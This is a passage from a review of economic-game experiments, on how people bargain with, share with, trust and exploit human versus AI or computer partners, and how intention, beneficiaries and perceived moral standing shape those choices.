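In the repeated version of their experiment, Güney and Newell gave responders a chance to teach proposers by rejecting offers. Responders played two rounds with one proposer and two with another, without knowing when they would change partners. After the second round, the researchers announced each pair's decisions to the other players, so a responder could build a reputation as well as influence her current partner. If responders rejected offers mainly to teach proposers, rejections should have become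 more common.

When the proposer could have offered 5/5, responders rejected 8/2 52% of the time in repeated play and 60% in the single round, a difference well within chance. When the proposer had no alternative, rejections rose from 14% in the single round to 49% in repeated play. Those repeated-play rejections were more common in the first round with each partner (74% and 62%) than in the second (42% and 17%). Each of these figures comes from only 24 people, but the pattern is what one would expect if responders were trying to influence a partner they would meet again.

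The proposer had no choice but to make those offers, so the rejections can hardly have been punishments for bad intentions. They look more like a demand for better treatment in later rounds, when the proposer might have more choice. The same motive may explain the strictness toward an AI in the 21-round game.

A habit of teaching proposers is harder to rule out as an explanation for rejections in one-round games. Güney and Newell considered whether participants already behaved as if they would meet the proposer again, in which case real repetition would add nothing. But a habit that general should also have raised rejections in the one-round game without an alternative, where only 14% rejected. To fit that result, the habit would have to apply when the proposer had chosen badly but not when the proposer had no choice, so the explanation would already depend on intention.

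Teaching also cannot explain why 37% of responders rejected an 8/2 offer set by a single coin toss. A refusal cannot change how a coin lands, and the proposer had not made the decision.

### Refusing when it costs the proposer nothing

In an ordinary ultimatum game, a rejection punishes the proposer, makes the payoffs equal by leaving both players with nothing, and expresses disapproval. In the impunity game, described earlier, the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects, so a rejection no longer punishes the proposer or makes the payoffs equal. If the responder turns down 2 out of 10, the proposer still gets 8 and the responder gets nothing.

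Disliking inequality cannot justify rejecting this offer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the responder's utility is 2 − 6α if she accepts and −8α if she rejects, because rejecting leaves her 8 behind instead of 6. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, which is positive for anyone who dislikes being behind. Adding the weight θ changes the advantage to 2 + 2θα, which is still positive, so the model predicts that she will accept however deliberate the offer was.

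Many people reject unfair offers in the impunity game, even though rejecting them cannot restore fairness. Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, scanned 15 students in Japan while they played ten rounds as responders, each supposedly with a different person. The sum was 1,000 yen (about $10), and half of the preprogrammed offers gave the responder only 100, 200 or 300 yen. Participants rejected about 45% of these unfair offers. Takagishi and colleagues cite three earlier experiments by Yamagishi and colleagues, with different methods, in which about 40% of participants rejected unfair offers.

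Rejections in the scanner coincided with activity in the right anterior insula, which Sanfey and colleagues had linked to unfair offers from people in the ultimatum game. Takagishi and colleagues argue that the activity reflects an emotional response to unfair treatment, because responders in the impunity game cannot make the split more equal. The sample was very small, and the earlier doubts about inferring anger from insula activity apply here too. The refusals themselves are more informative, because people gave up money for a reason other than improving the split.

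One possible reason people refuse low offers is self-respect. Taking 200 yen from someone who has kept 800 can feel like agreeing to be treated that way, and refusing avoids that even if the other person loses nothing. If this is why people refuse, intention should matter a great deal, because a responder can feel demeaned by a low offer that a person chose, while one set by dice is only bad luck.

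People might instead follow a rule against accepting very unequal splits, and the source of the split would then matter much less. Takagishi and colleagues told participants that all the proposers were people, so their results cannot distinguish responders who refused because they felt insulted from those who refused because a fifth of the money was too small a share. Repeating the impunity game with dice in place of the proposers would distinguish the two motives, because a responder protecting her self-respect would take the 200 yen, while one following the rule would still refuse it.

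## The beneficiary: who receives the machine's money?

When dice set a low offer, nobody has chosen it, but a person still gets the larger share. When a computer offers $2 out of $10, often nobody receives the other $8. A responder who accepts the computer's $2 may be excusing an offer that nobody intended, or she may accept because no one ends up with more than she does.

Replacing a proposer's choice with dice therefore removes the decision but leaves the profit, while replacing the proposer with a computer often removes both.

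Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't include intention, but it still predicts that some responders will accept a low offer from a computer that they would reject from a person, if nobody receives the computer's share. A responder with α = 0.5 rejects $2 out of $10 whether a person or dice set the offer, because accepting would leave another person $6 ahead of her. If nobody receives the computer's $8, her partner's payoff is zero, and accepting puts her $2 ahead. The model also includes a dislike of being ahead, with a weight β that is less than one. Accepting is therefore worth 2 − 2β, which is always more than zero, so she accepts however much she dislikes being behind.

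Inequality aversion alone can therefore explain why people accept low offers from a computer, provided they believe that nobody gets its share. It cannot explain their leniency toward dice. It also predicts that people with this belief would never reject a computer's offer, yet participants in the 2003 scanner experiment rejected about a third of the computer's $1 offers. Some of them may have assumed that the other $9 would go to somebody.

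### What experimenters say about the money

Von Schenk and colleagues sorted 160 experiments by what the instructions told participants about the machine's earnings. Only nine told them that a person received the money. Another 14 said that the machine itself earned it, and five said that nobody did. The remaining 132 said nothing about it.

It is unclear what it means for a machine to earn money. Von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that machines need or desire money. The average was 25.8, compared with 82.6 for humans. Average agreement was higher, at 64.6, that machines can behave as if they desire money because someone programmed them to.

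To find out how much these instructions matter, the researchers recruited 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision maker played one of two games for 30 rounds with either a human or a machine partner. One round, picked at random, counted for payment.

The first was a dictator game in which participants chose between two splits, one better for themselves and one better for the partner. In the second, which the researchers call the reciprocity game, the partner moved first, either settling for a fixed split or letting the participant choose between two others. Handing over the choice was kind if the fixed split would have been better for the partner and worse for the participant, and unkind if it was the other way round. An algorithm trained to imitate human players chose the machine's moves.

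The table shows how often participants chose the more generous split, with both games combined, and how many of the 160 earlier experiments handled the machine's money the same way.

| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices | Earlier experiments with this arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The person | 29.9% | Not applicable |
| Machine | Another participant (a token player) | 24.3% | 7 |
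| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% | 2 |
| Machine | Participants received no information | 14.5% | 132 |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% | 14 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | 5 |

Generosity fell by about 21 percentage points between the first row and the last. Replacing the human partner with a machine, while another participant still received the money, accounts for 6 of those points, and removing the payee accounts for the other 15. Most of the apparent stinginess toward machines in this experiment was therefore a response to no person receiving the money.

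In the dictator game alone, having a token player almost doubled people's willingness to share compared with giving them no information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The remaining gap between a person and a machine with a token player is harder to explain in that game, because the human recipient makes no decisions either. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that having a machine between giver and recipient makes the recipient feel more distant.

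They also estimated the weights in the weighted-sum model from the start of this report. When participants were ahead of a human partner, β was 0.35, so they would give up about 53 pence to raise the partner's payoff by £1. When they were ahead of a machine with a human payee, β was about 0.25, and they would give up about 31 pence. Without a payee, or without information, β was close to zero. Between 3% and 5% of participants still chose a generous split when it would neither benefit a human nor increase the total. The researchers attributed this to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

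### Falling behind a machine

The estimates of α fit the inequality explanation less well. In this model, a negative α means that a person who is behind dislikes the partner's gains. Von Schenk and colleagues found an α of −0.07 with human partners and values between −0.12 and 0.04 with machines. They conclude that people dislike being behind a machine as much as being behind a person, whoever gets the machine's money. If so, a responder might resent a computer's $8 even when nobody receives it.

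However, all these estimates are close to zero. A responder needs an α below −1/3 to reject $2 out of $10, so the average participant would have accepted that offer from anyone. We can learn little from the average about the minority who reject such offers from a person, and theirs is the behaviour that needs explaining. In addition, participants who ignored unpaid money altogether would have an α of zero, which is within the range found for machines.

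The results on reciprocity have a similar limit, so the experiment provides good evidence about generosity but rather little about rejection. After a kind first move, participants gave more weight to the payoff of a human partner or a machine with a human payee, but not to that of a machine with no payee. An unkind first move did not reduce the weight they gave even to a human partner, so there was no punishment of people to compare with the treatment of machines.

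The researchers also grouped participants by their pattern of choices. They called those who strongly preferred being ahead "spiteful". This group included 11% of participants with a human partner and 55% of those who knew that nobody would receive the machine's money. "Spiteful" is an odd word for the second case, since keeping a machine's score low harms nobody when nobody gets the money.

### What people assume when nobody tells them

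Participants who received no information about the machine's money were about as selfish as those who learned that the machine kept it. After the game, von Schenk and colleagues asked them what they thought happened to the money. The most common answer, from 41.9%, was that nobody got it. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play, and only 18.2% gave that answer.

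The researchers conclude that players formed their beliefs in a self-serving way. A dictator who has kept most of the money can feel better about it by believing that nobody lost anything. People who only read the instructions had kept no money, so they didn't have this reason to believe it.

This comparison has a weakness. Among the players, 3.8% said that the money stayed with the experimenter, compared with 21.4% of the readers. Unpaid money normally does stay with the experimenter, so this answer can mean the same thing as saying that no one received it. Together, the two answers account for 46% of the players and 40% of the readers, a difference well within chance. The groups may have agreed about where the money went and differed over whether to call the experimenter a recipient. A different research assistant sorted the answers in each study, which could also have affected the percentages.

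Self-serving beliefs could still explain the difference in wording, because players who believe "nobody gets it" have no one to feel guilty about. But the players answered after making their choices, so the belief may have been an excuse for selfishness rather than its cause. Asking some players before the game and others afterwards would help separate these two possibilities.

Whether the machine's money goes to nobody or to the experimenter matters in other experiments too. The programmer in the third row of the table was one of the experimenters, who put the money into the research budget, and participants were nearly as generous in that condition as they were with a token player. In *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, the computer's winnings went back to lab funds, so some responders may also have felt that rejecting an offer cost somebody money.

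### Bargaining with a language model

In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points in up to three stages. The first player proposed a split. The second player could accept it or make a counteroffer. The first player could then accept that or make a final offer. If the second player rejected the final offer, both got nothing.

Points lose value with each delay, especially for the second player. A point is worth its full value in the first stage. In the second stage it is worth 60% of that to the first player and 40% to the second, and in the third stage 36% and 16%. Two selfish players would reason backwards from the last stage, where the first player could take all 100 points, worth 36. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 points in the second stage, since 60 × 0.6 = 36, and would keep 40 points worth only 16. Knowing this, the first player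 would need to offer only 16 points at the start, but almost nobody offered so little.

Each participant played ten rounds, switching between the two roles at random. There were three treatments of 26 participants each. In the first, people bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, and learned that its points would not count toward anyone's pay.

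In the third treatment, they also bargained with GPT-5.4, but each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what an AI in the same role had earned from somebody else. The researchers did not state that a participant's own AI partner might be earning money for another person, to avoid hinting at the behaviour they expected. Participants could work this out from the payment rule, and 24 of the 26 said afterwards that they had known.

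| Partner | Average opening offer by people | Equal splits among 130 opening offers | Unfair opening offers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 41.7 points | 27 | 85.3% |
| AI whose points paid nobody | 38.2 points | 9 | 86.0% |
| AI whose points might pay a person | 38.3 points | 11 | 97.6% |

People offered more to other people than to an AI, and they did not offer the AI more when someone might receive its money. But the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The regression estimate is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true effect could be almost as large as the gap between offers to human and AI partners.

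Proposers also have a strategic reason to keep their offers the same. A proposer who expects an AI to accept 38 points gains nothing by offering more, so a higher offer requires enough generosity to give up some of a strong bargaining position. A dictator doesn't have to consider whether an offer will be accepted, which may be why a payee had a clear effect on sharing in the online experiment.

Responders initially seem to have treated humans and the AI without a payee alike. In the last five rounds, however, they were less willing to accept unfair offers from humans than from that AI, after the regression controlled for offer size. Acceptance of the AI's unfair offers rose close to 100% as people gained experience, while acceptance of unfair human offers changed much less. Rejections were rare in all three treatments, so this split by rounds is weak evidence, but there may be a difference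 that developed over time and doesn't show in the overall figures of 85% and 86%.

The payee had its clearest effect on responders. They rejected 18 of 129 unfair offers when the AI's points paid nobody and only 3 of 126 when the points might pay a person. Each person made several of these decisions, so the 255 choices were not independent, but the difference remained significant when Fu and colleagues accounted for this. The payee did not significantly change how participants saw the AI, including whether they thought it had intentions or emotions. This makes it more likely that they were responding to how a rejection would affect another person.

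### Why a payee can raise or lower rejections

Inequality aversion predicts that a responder should be more likely to reject an offer when a person receives the AI's points, which is the opposite of what happened in Osaka. That person would be doing better than the responder, whereas if nobody receives the points, she is not really behind anyone.

Giving the machine's share to a person can make a responder less likely to reject a low offer only if she has some reason to reject it in the first place. Suppose refusing a stingy split is worth $3 to her, because she follows a rule against accepting such splits or wants to protest. She rejects $2 from a computer when nobody gets the other $8. But if a stranger gets the $8, and she values each dollar that goes to a stranger at 20 cents, accepting is worth $3.60 to her ($2 plus $1.60), so she takes the $2.

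The 18 rejections in the second treatment suggest that some people did have such a reason. Nearly all of the AI's opening offers were 40 points. A responder who rejected 40 could not come out ahead, since even all 100 points in the second stage would be worth only 40 to her. Participants also knew that the AI's points were worthless. Those who rejected an offer either disliked the split or had not yet understood the game. Acceptance rose over the rounds, which suggests that misunderstanding explains some of the rejections.

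Who collects the money also changes whom a rejection hurts. A person who proposes a low split for their own benefit loses money if the responder rejects it. When a machine proposes the split and a token player collects the money, the loss falls on the token player, who did nothing wrong. A responder who wants to punish then has no suitable target, and one who wants to avoid harming bystanders has a reason to accept.

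Low offers could produce the opposite result. An offer of 40 out of 100 leaves the payee only 20 points ahead. In a one-round ultimatum game, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that a responder will reject 40 out of 100 only if her α is above 2, but will reject 20 out of 100 if it is above one third. Many more people should therefore resent a payee who gets 80 than one who gets 60. The Osaka results provide little basis for predicting whether adding a payee would make people accept $2 out of $10 more often.

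People may also partly blame the payee for the machine's offers if the payee sent it to bargain. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people considered an unfair split in the dictator game even less appropriate from a machine acting for someone than from a person. A token player is easier to excuse because they had no part in setting up the machine.

Ozkes and colleagues ran a one-round ultimatum game and varied whether the algorithm imitated people, tried to maximise its gains or came with no explanation. These differences generally did not matter, but participants became more willing to "forgo higher payoffs" when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings.

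That phrase could describe either role, since a proposer forgoes money by offering more and a responder does so by rejecting an offer. If it means that proposers were more generous, the result would fit the dictator results and would not conflict with how responders behaved in Osaka. If it means that responders rejected more offers, the result would be the reverse of what Fu and colleagues found. They cite the earlier experiment as evidence of stronger concern for an AI with a human beneficiary, and they based their correct prediction about responders partly on it. In both experiments, a beneficiary changed how people bargained, but the findings may not agree about rejection.

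A larger experiment found little sign that a machine fares better in bargaining when there is a person behind it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed the choices of 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over 12 points, where any two players could agree on a split. All the players were human, but some carried an AI label. The instructions said either that the AIs acted independently or that other players might have delegated their decisions to the AIs.

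In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned 16.0 pence less per round than those labelled as human when the AIs supposedly acted independently, and 14.8 pence less when they supposedly acted for someone. The difference between these two gaps has a margin of error of about 8 pence either way, so having the AI act for a person could have halved the penalty or made it considerably worse. Players also made lower opening offers to AI partners under both descriptions. Similarly, the proposers in Osaka offered an AI no more when its points might pay a person.

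## Moral standing: generosity, guilt and exploitation

A partner has moral standing in a player's eyes if the player thinks the partner can be wronged. In experiments by von Schenk and colleagues, paying a machine's earnings to a person made participants much more generous toward it, but letting the machine keep the money made little difference. Most participants apparently did not see the machine as someone who could lose out.

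### Agency and experience

Psychologists distinguish two capacities that people may see in another mind. Perceived agency is the capacity to plan and act, and perceived experience is the capacity to feel. Someone might think a chess program has a good deal of agency and no experience, and a newborn baby the reverse.

Agency should matter more for blame, because blame depends on whether the proposer could have chosen another offer, not on whether it has feelings. Experience should matter more for giving. In a dictator game, the dictator has a reason to give if the recipient's life can go better or worse. The recipient makes no decisions, so being good at making them is no reason to receive money. A responder who rejects an offer in order to make the proposer suffer needs to see the proposer as having both capacities, because she wants to hurt someone who is to blame and will mind losing the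 $8.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo provide some support for the link between agency and blame. In a randomised experiment that changed how people perceived machines, participants judged machines more as they judged humans when the machines seemed more able to plan and act, but not when they seemed more able to feel. The experiment dealt with moral judgements, so it leaves open whether seeing a machine as able to feel makes people more generous towards it.

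Most comparisons between humans and computers can't separate the capacity to think from the capacity to feel, because people think machines lack both. In nine studies reported in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. This dislike was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel.

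### Less generosity but similar trust

The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. Zhou and colleagues measured each difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. A g of −0.65 means the average person facing a machine scored lower than about 74% of the people facing a human, if the scores follow a bell curve.

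| Response | What it covers | g (machine compared with human) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | Helping or sharing, for example in a dictator game | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | Moral acts and intentions, feelings of guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Agency attribution | Seeing the partner as able to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
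| Responsibility attribution | Giving the partner credit or blame | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Behavioural trust | Relying on the partner at some risk | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | Anticipating and reacting to the partner's moves in a game | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

People gave less to machines but trusted them about as much as they trusted humans. Unlike a dictator's gift, trusting a partner with money can be entirely selfish, since the player may do it only to get more back. If people simply regarded machines as unreliable or hostile, they should have trusted them less too. The researchers conclude that people see capable agents as having as much "instrumental value" (value as a means to something else) as humans but less "intrinsic value" (value for their own sake).

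The estimate for prosocial behaviour rests on only nine studies. Their results are fairly consistent, but the researchers tested for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, which excluded both prosocial behaviour and moral engagement. The estimate also combines sharing money with other kinds of consideration, such as adapting to a partner's point of view in a joint task. The analysis didn't account for who received the machine's money, so part of the −0.65 may just reflect participants' belief that nobody would get it.

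The near-zero result for strategic behaviour should also be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers' definition allows for motives such as fairness and reciprocity as well as profit. The strategic category may therefore include some behaviour that was meant to count as prosocial.

The evidence on agency is less relevant to economic games than the large average suggests. The gap was −1.25 when people met their partner face to face, but only −0.37, and not statistically significant, when they interacted through a computer. Most players in these games interact through a computer. People assigned machines less responsibility in imagined situations, but the three laboratory studies with live interaction found no significant difference. Perceived experience, which should matter most for giving, is not among the 23 responses that the researchers pooled, and no study with generative AI met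 their criteria.

### Exploiting a partner who cooperates

People could cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to let them down, or because they don't mind letting it down. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) designed nine experiments to distinguish these explanations. The 1,975 participants, recruited online in the United States, each played one game once, against either another person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. The researchers told participants that its developers were trying to make it as sensitive to outcomes as humans are. Each point was worth two cents.

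In the trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100, which leaves the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust cannot explain a selfish choice.

When the first player was a person, 75% of second players chose the equal outcome, compared with 34% when the first player was an AI. In the weighted-sum model, sharing is worth 70 and taking everything is worth 100(1 − β), so a player shares if β is above 0.3. Von Schenk and colleagues estimate β at 0.35 toward a person, just above this threshold, and close to zero toward a machine without a payee.

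Participants played three other games in which both players chose at the same time:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 70 points if they cooperate and 30 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets nothing.
- In chicken, mutual cooperation again pays 70 each and a lone defector gets 100, but the cooperator still gets 20. If both defect, both get nothing.
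- In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays 100 each. A defector gets 50 whatever the other player does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

Karpus and his coauthors also asked participants what they expected their partner to do.

| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
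| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants' expectations about people and AI did not differ significantly in any game. Even among those who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. First players in the trust game, who had to take a risk but could not exploit anybody, cooperated with the AI as readily as with a person. These results suggest that participants had less regard for the AI than for a person, and there is little sign that they distrusted it.

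The stag hunt tested whether people simply like beating machines. A player who defects against a cooperator scores 50 points to the partner's zero, but would have scored 50 more by cooperating. Participants cooperated with the AI almost as often as with people, so when they exploited it, they seem to have done so to gain points rather than for the pleasure of winning.

The evidence from the trust game is much stronger than that from the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. The researchers used one-tailed tests, and with two-tailed tests the gaps in those two games would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. This may help explain why Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, found no difference between human and artificial partners in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In repeated games, their participants cooperated less with the artificial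 agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, however, people who could chat with GPT-5.2 began a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperating about as much as human pairs had in an earlier experiment.

### Was the machine being kind?

Cooperating in the trust game may not be an act of kindness. A first player who lets the second player decide hopes to get 70 points instead of 30, so the second player may not feel indebted. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game in which the partner had nothing to gain by cooperating.

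The participant first decided whether to continue the game. If they did, the partner could stop or give the participant the final decision. The partner could not earn more by continuing than by stopping, and risked ending up with nothing. If the partner continued, the participant chose between splitting four stars equally and keeping them all. Each star was worth 50 cents. When the partner was a person, 43% of participants shared, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Earlier in the game, 86% had been willing to continue with a person and 91% with an AI, so participants were no less confident that an AI partner would be kind.

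The researchers suggest that people may not regard a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. A person who cooperates presumably had to weigh the temptation to be selfish against helping both players. People may assume that an AI just pursues the objective somebody gave it, in which case there is no favour to return.

This explanation concerns agency more than experience, so exploitation is not clear evidence that people ignore machines because they think machines feel nothing. A player could believe that an AI has feelings and still not feel indebted to it. The dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient has done nothing for the player to repay.

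Participants may also have exploited the AI because they thought nobody would lose money. In later versions of the trust game, the researchers told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it. But taking a dollar from an unnamed institution is different from taking it from another participant, so this result doesn't settle how much regard people have for the machine itself.

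De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch offer another explanation in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*. In the first of their four experiments, people gave more money to a human than to a computer, and the researchers relate such differences to how people sort others into social groups. Karpus and his coauthors doubt that their own results reflect ordinary bias against outsiders, because people usually cooperate less with outsiders when they expect less cooperation from them, and participants did not expect less from the AI. That argument works for games in which expectations matter, but someone making a gift doesn't need to predict the recipient's behaviour, so group membership could still affect generosity.

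### Guilt in the United States and Japan

If people think exploiting a machine wrongs nobody, they should feel little guilt about it. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) found in *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* that people tended to feel less guilty about making unfair offers to a machine than to a human. The American participants who took all four stars in the kindness game also reported less guilt when their partner was an AI.

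In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with earlier American ones. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese second players shared with a person and 56% with an AI. The American figures were 75% and 34%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with people and AI at almost the same rate, 41% and 42%.

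Participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6 after learning the outcome. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI in either game, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. In Japan, guilt did not differ significantly between exploiting a person and exploiting an AI.

These averages include only people who chose to exploit their partner, so they probably understate the American difference in guilt. Only a quarter of American second players in the trust game exploited a person, and they were presumably among those least prone to guilt. The two thirds who exploited the AI reported less guilt than they did, even though this larger group must have included many people who would have felt bad about exploiting a human.

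The researchers' claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan is too strong. Across both games, among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

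The American participants played in 2019 and the Japanese participants in 2021, so the pandemic could have affected the comparison. But it probably doesn't explain the trust game result, since Americans who played that game in 2020 still exploited the AI.

Guilt may restrain people in Japan from exploiting machines, but the study shows only that guilt and restraint occur together. People could also report more guilt because they think they ought to. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey in which Japanese respondents were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, which would fit the idea that perceived experience gives a partner moral standing. They also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who gains or loses through the machine. In that last case, the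 machine would be a stand-in for someone else, and the restraint would be little evidence that the machine itself has moral standing in participants' eyes.

### Computers as social actors

A long-standing view in research on human-computer interaction predicts much smaller differences. Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that people automatically respond socially to computers, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. *The Sharing Game*, a study of how students divide points with another player, describes the strong form of this thesis, in which people apply the same social rules to computers as to one another.

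Nass tested this by having people work with a helpful or unhelpful computer, then asking them to do a boring colour-matching task for a computer. He explains in Hot Air's *No mercy for robots?* (2013) that people did much more of the task for a computer that had helped them than for another computer in the room. If the first computer had been unhelpful, they did more for the other one.

People may follow a similar rule with robots. In *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games* (Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross, 2023), 70 people played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a palm-sized robot. The robot shared in a random half of the rounds, and participants tended to copy its previous move. Although the experimenter had told them that the robot's memory would be erased if it lost, participants were generous to it only when their own scores were high.

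Both experiments provide evidence that people reciprocate with machines, but neither tested whether they do so as strongly as with humans. Participants could also have copied the robot's last move purely out of self-interest, to train it. The thesis is right that people don't treat computers as mere objects, but its strong form conflicts with the gaps in generosity and exploitation between human and machine partners.

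A theory that Zhou and colleagues describe in their meta-analysis could reconcile the two by separating automatic reactions from deliberate ones. It predicts that people have the same automatic reactions to a lifelike partner whether or not they think it is human, but respond more strongly to humans when they have time to deliberate. Deciding whether to give up 60 cents gives people time to remember that their partner is a machine. Even then, the machine's conduct may matter. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) report that fair language-model agents could win as much cooperation as humans.

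### Gifts to a computer

Some people give money to a computer even when nobody will receive it. These gifts look like mistakes, and people who misunderstand the game with a computer probably misunderstand it with a person too. Some of the money that people give to humans might then come from confusion, which would make the games a less reliable measure of generosity.

*Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers* (Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered studies in which participants played economic games with humans or with a computer. In the first, 468 people played a dictator game. The other two, with 313 people each, used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone.

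People who gave more to a computer also tended to give more to humans, as the confusion explanation implies. But when asked why they had given money to the computer, participants said they had acted as if they were playing with humans. They may have understood the rules and followed their habit of sharing. Habit would also explain the link between the two games, because someone who usually shares would give more in both.

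People's later explanations of their choices are weak evidence, since someone who misread the instructions might give the same explanation to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also examined Honesty-Humility, a personality trait linked to giving in earlier work, and found that its effect varied within and between the games. They conclude that both confusion and real concern for others contribute to giving.

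Suppose dictators give an average of $2 to a person and 50 cents to a computer whose money nobody collects. If the 50 cents comes entirely from confusion, and confusion adds the same amount with either partner, then only $1.50 of the gift to a person reflects generosity. If the 50 cents comes from a habit of sharing, the full $2 may reflect generosity. Dictators give the person $1.50 more in both cases, so the possibility of confusion casts more doubt on how generous people are than on whether they favour humans over machines.

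A habit of sharing fits the norm model better than the weighted-sum model. Someone who follows a rule to split money fairly may apply it to a computer without believing the computer has any use for the money.

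## Avatars and delegates: when a machine stands for a person

Money given to a computer benefits no one if nobody collects it. But many machines act for a person, and a player who treats such a machine badly takes money from that person. When a delegate acts for a person, economists call that person the principal. Machines that stand for a person differ in how much they decide on their own.

| Partner | Who chooses the offer | Who gains or loses |
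|---|---|---|
| Avatar | A person, during the game | That person |
| AI delegate with fixed instructions | A person, before the game | That person |
| AI delegate with discretion | The machine | The person it acts for |
| Autonomous agent acting for nobody | The machine | Nobody, or whoever the experimenter names |

Communication researchers use "avatar" more loosely. Nowak and Fox (2018), in *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*, note that these researchers don't define it consistently but agree that it is a digital representation of a user. A figure that represents a user while software makes its moves would fit that description, but in an economic game it is a delegate because the user did not choose the offer.

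### Believing that a person is in control

Comparing an avatar with an autonomous agent is a good way to measure a partner effect, because the same figure can appear on the screen and make the same moves in both cases. The only difference is who the player thinks is controlling it.

Zhou and colleagues describe the threshold model of social influence, the theory mentioned earlier that separates automatic reactions from deliberate ones. It predicts stronger deliberate responses to an avatar than to an equally realistic autonomous agent, but the same automatic reactions to both. The threshold is how realistic a figure must be before people treat it socially, and it is higher when people think a computer controls the figure.

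Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, pooled research comparing avatars with agents and found that avatars had more social influence. This supports the first half of the model but is less informative about the second half because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the analysis combined feelings, opinions, task performance and physiological measurements into one average. That average can't show whether automatic and deliberate responses differ. The skin conductance experiment described earlier seems to count against the model, since arousal is hardly deliberate and yet it rose only for unfair offers from people. However, the model's prediction applies only to partners that seem equally lifelike.

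*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which people treated avatars more fairly than autonomous agents in the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games.

De Melo and his coauthors expected people to treat a delegate more like an autonomous agent than like an avatar. They argued that participants in earlier experiments had treated machines less fairly even though they probably assumed that somebody received the machine's money, since nobody thinks a robot will spend its winnings. But when von Schenk and colleagues collected guesses about who received the money, the most common guess was that nobody did, which casts doubt on this argument.

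### Acting through a delegate

There were good reasons to expect people to be more selfish when acting through a machine. Human intermediaries can make harsh decisions easier to get away with. De Melo and colleagues describe research finding that consumers were less angry about a steep rise in a drug's price when the company acted through an intermediary. In earlier research on people who programmed software agents, some studies found that the agents behaved just as their programmers did, while others found that people demanded more when negotiating through an agent.

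In the first of their four experiments, de Melo and colleagues recruited 197 people in the United States to act as proposers. Each played one ultimatum game and one impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the offer is rejected. In each game, they divided 20 tickets for a lottery with a $30 prize. Some made their offers directly, while others entered them in advance as instructions to a computer agent. The agent had no discretion, so it was much like an avatar, except that its owner made the decision earlier.

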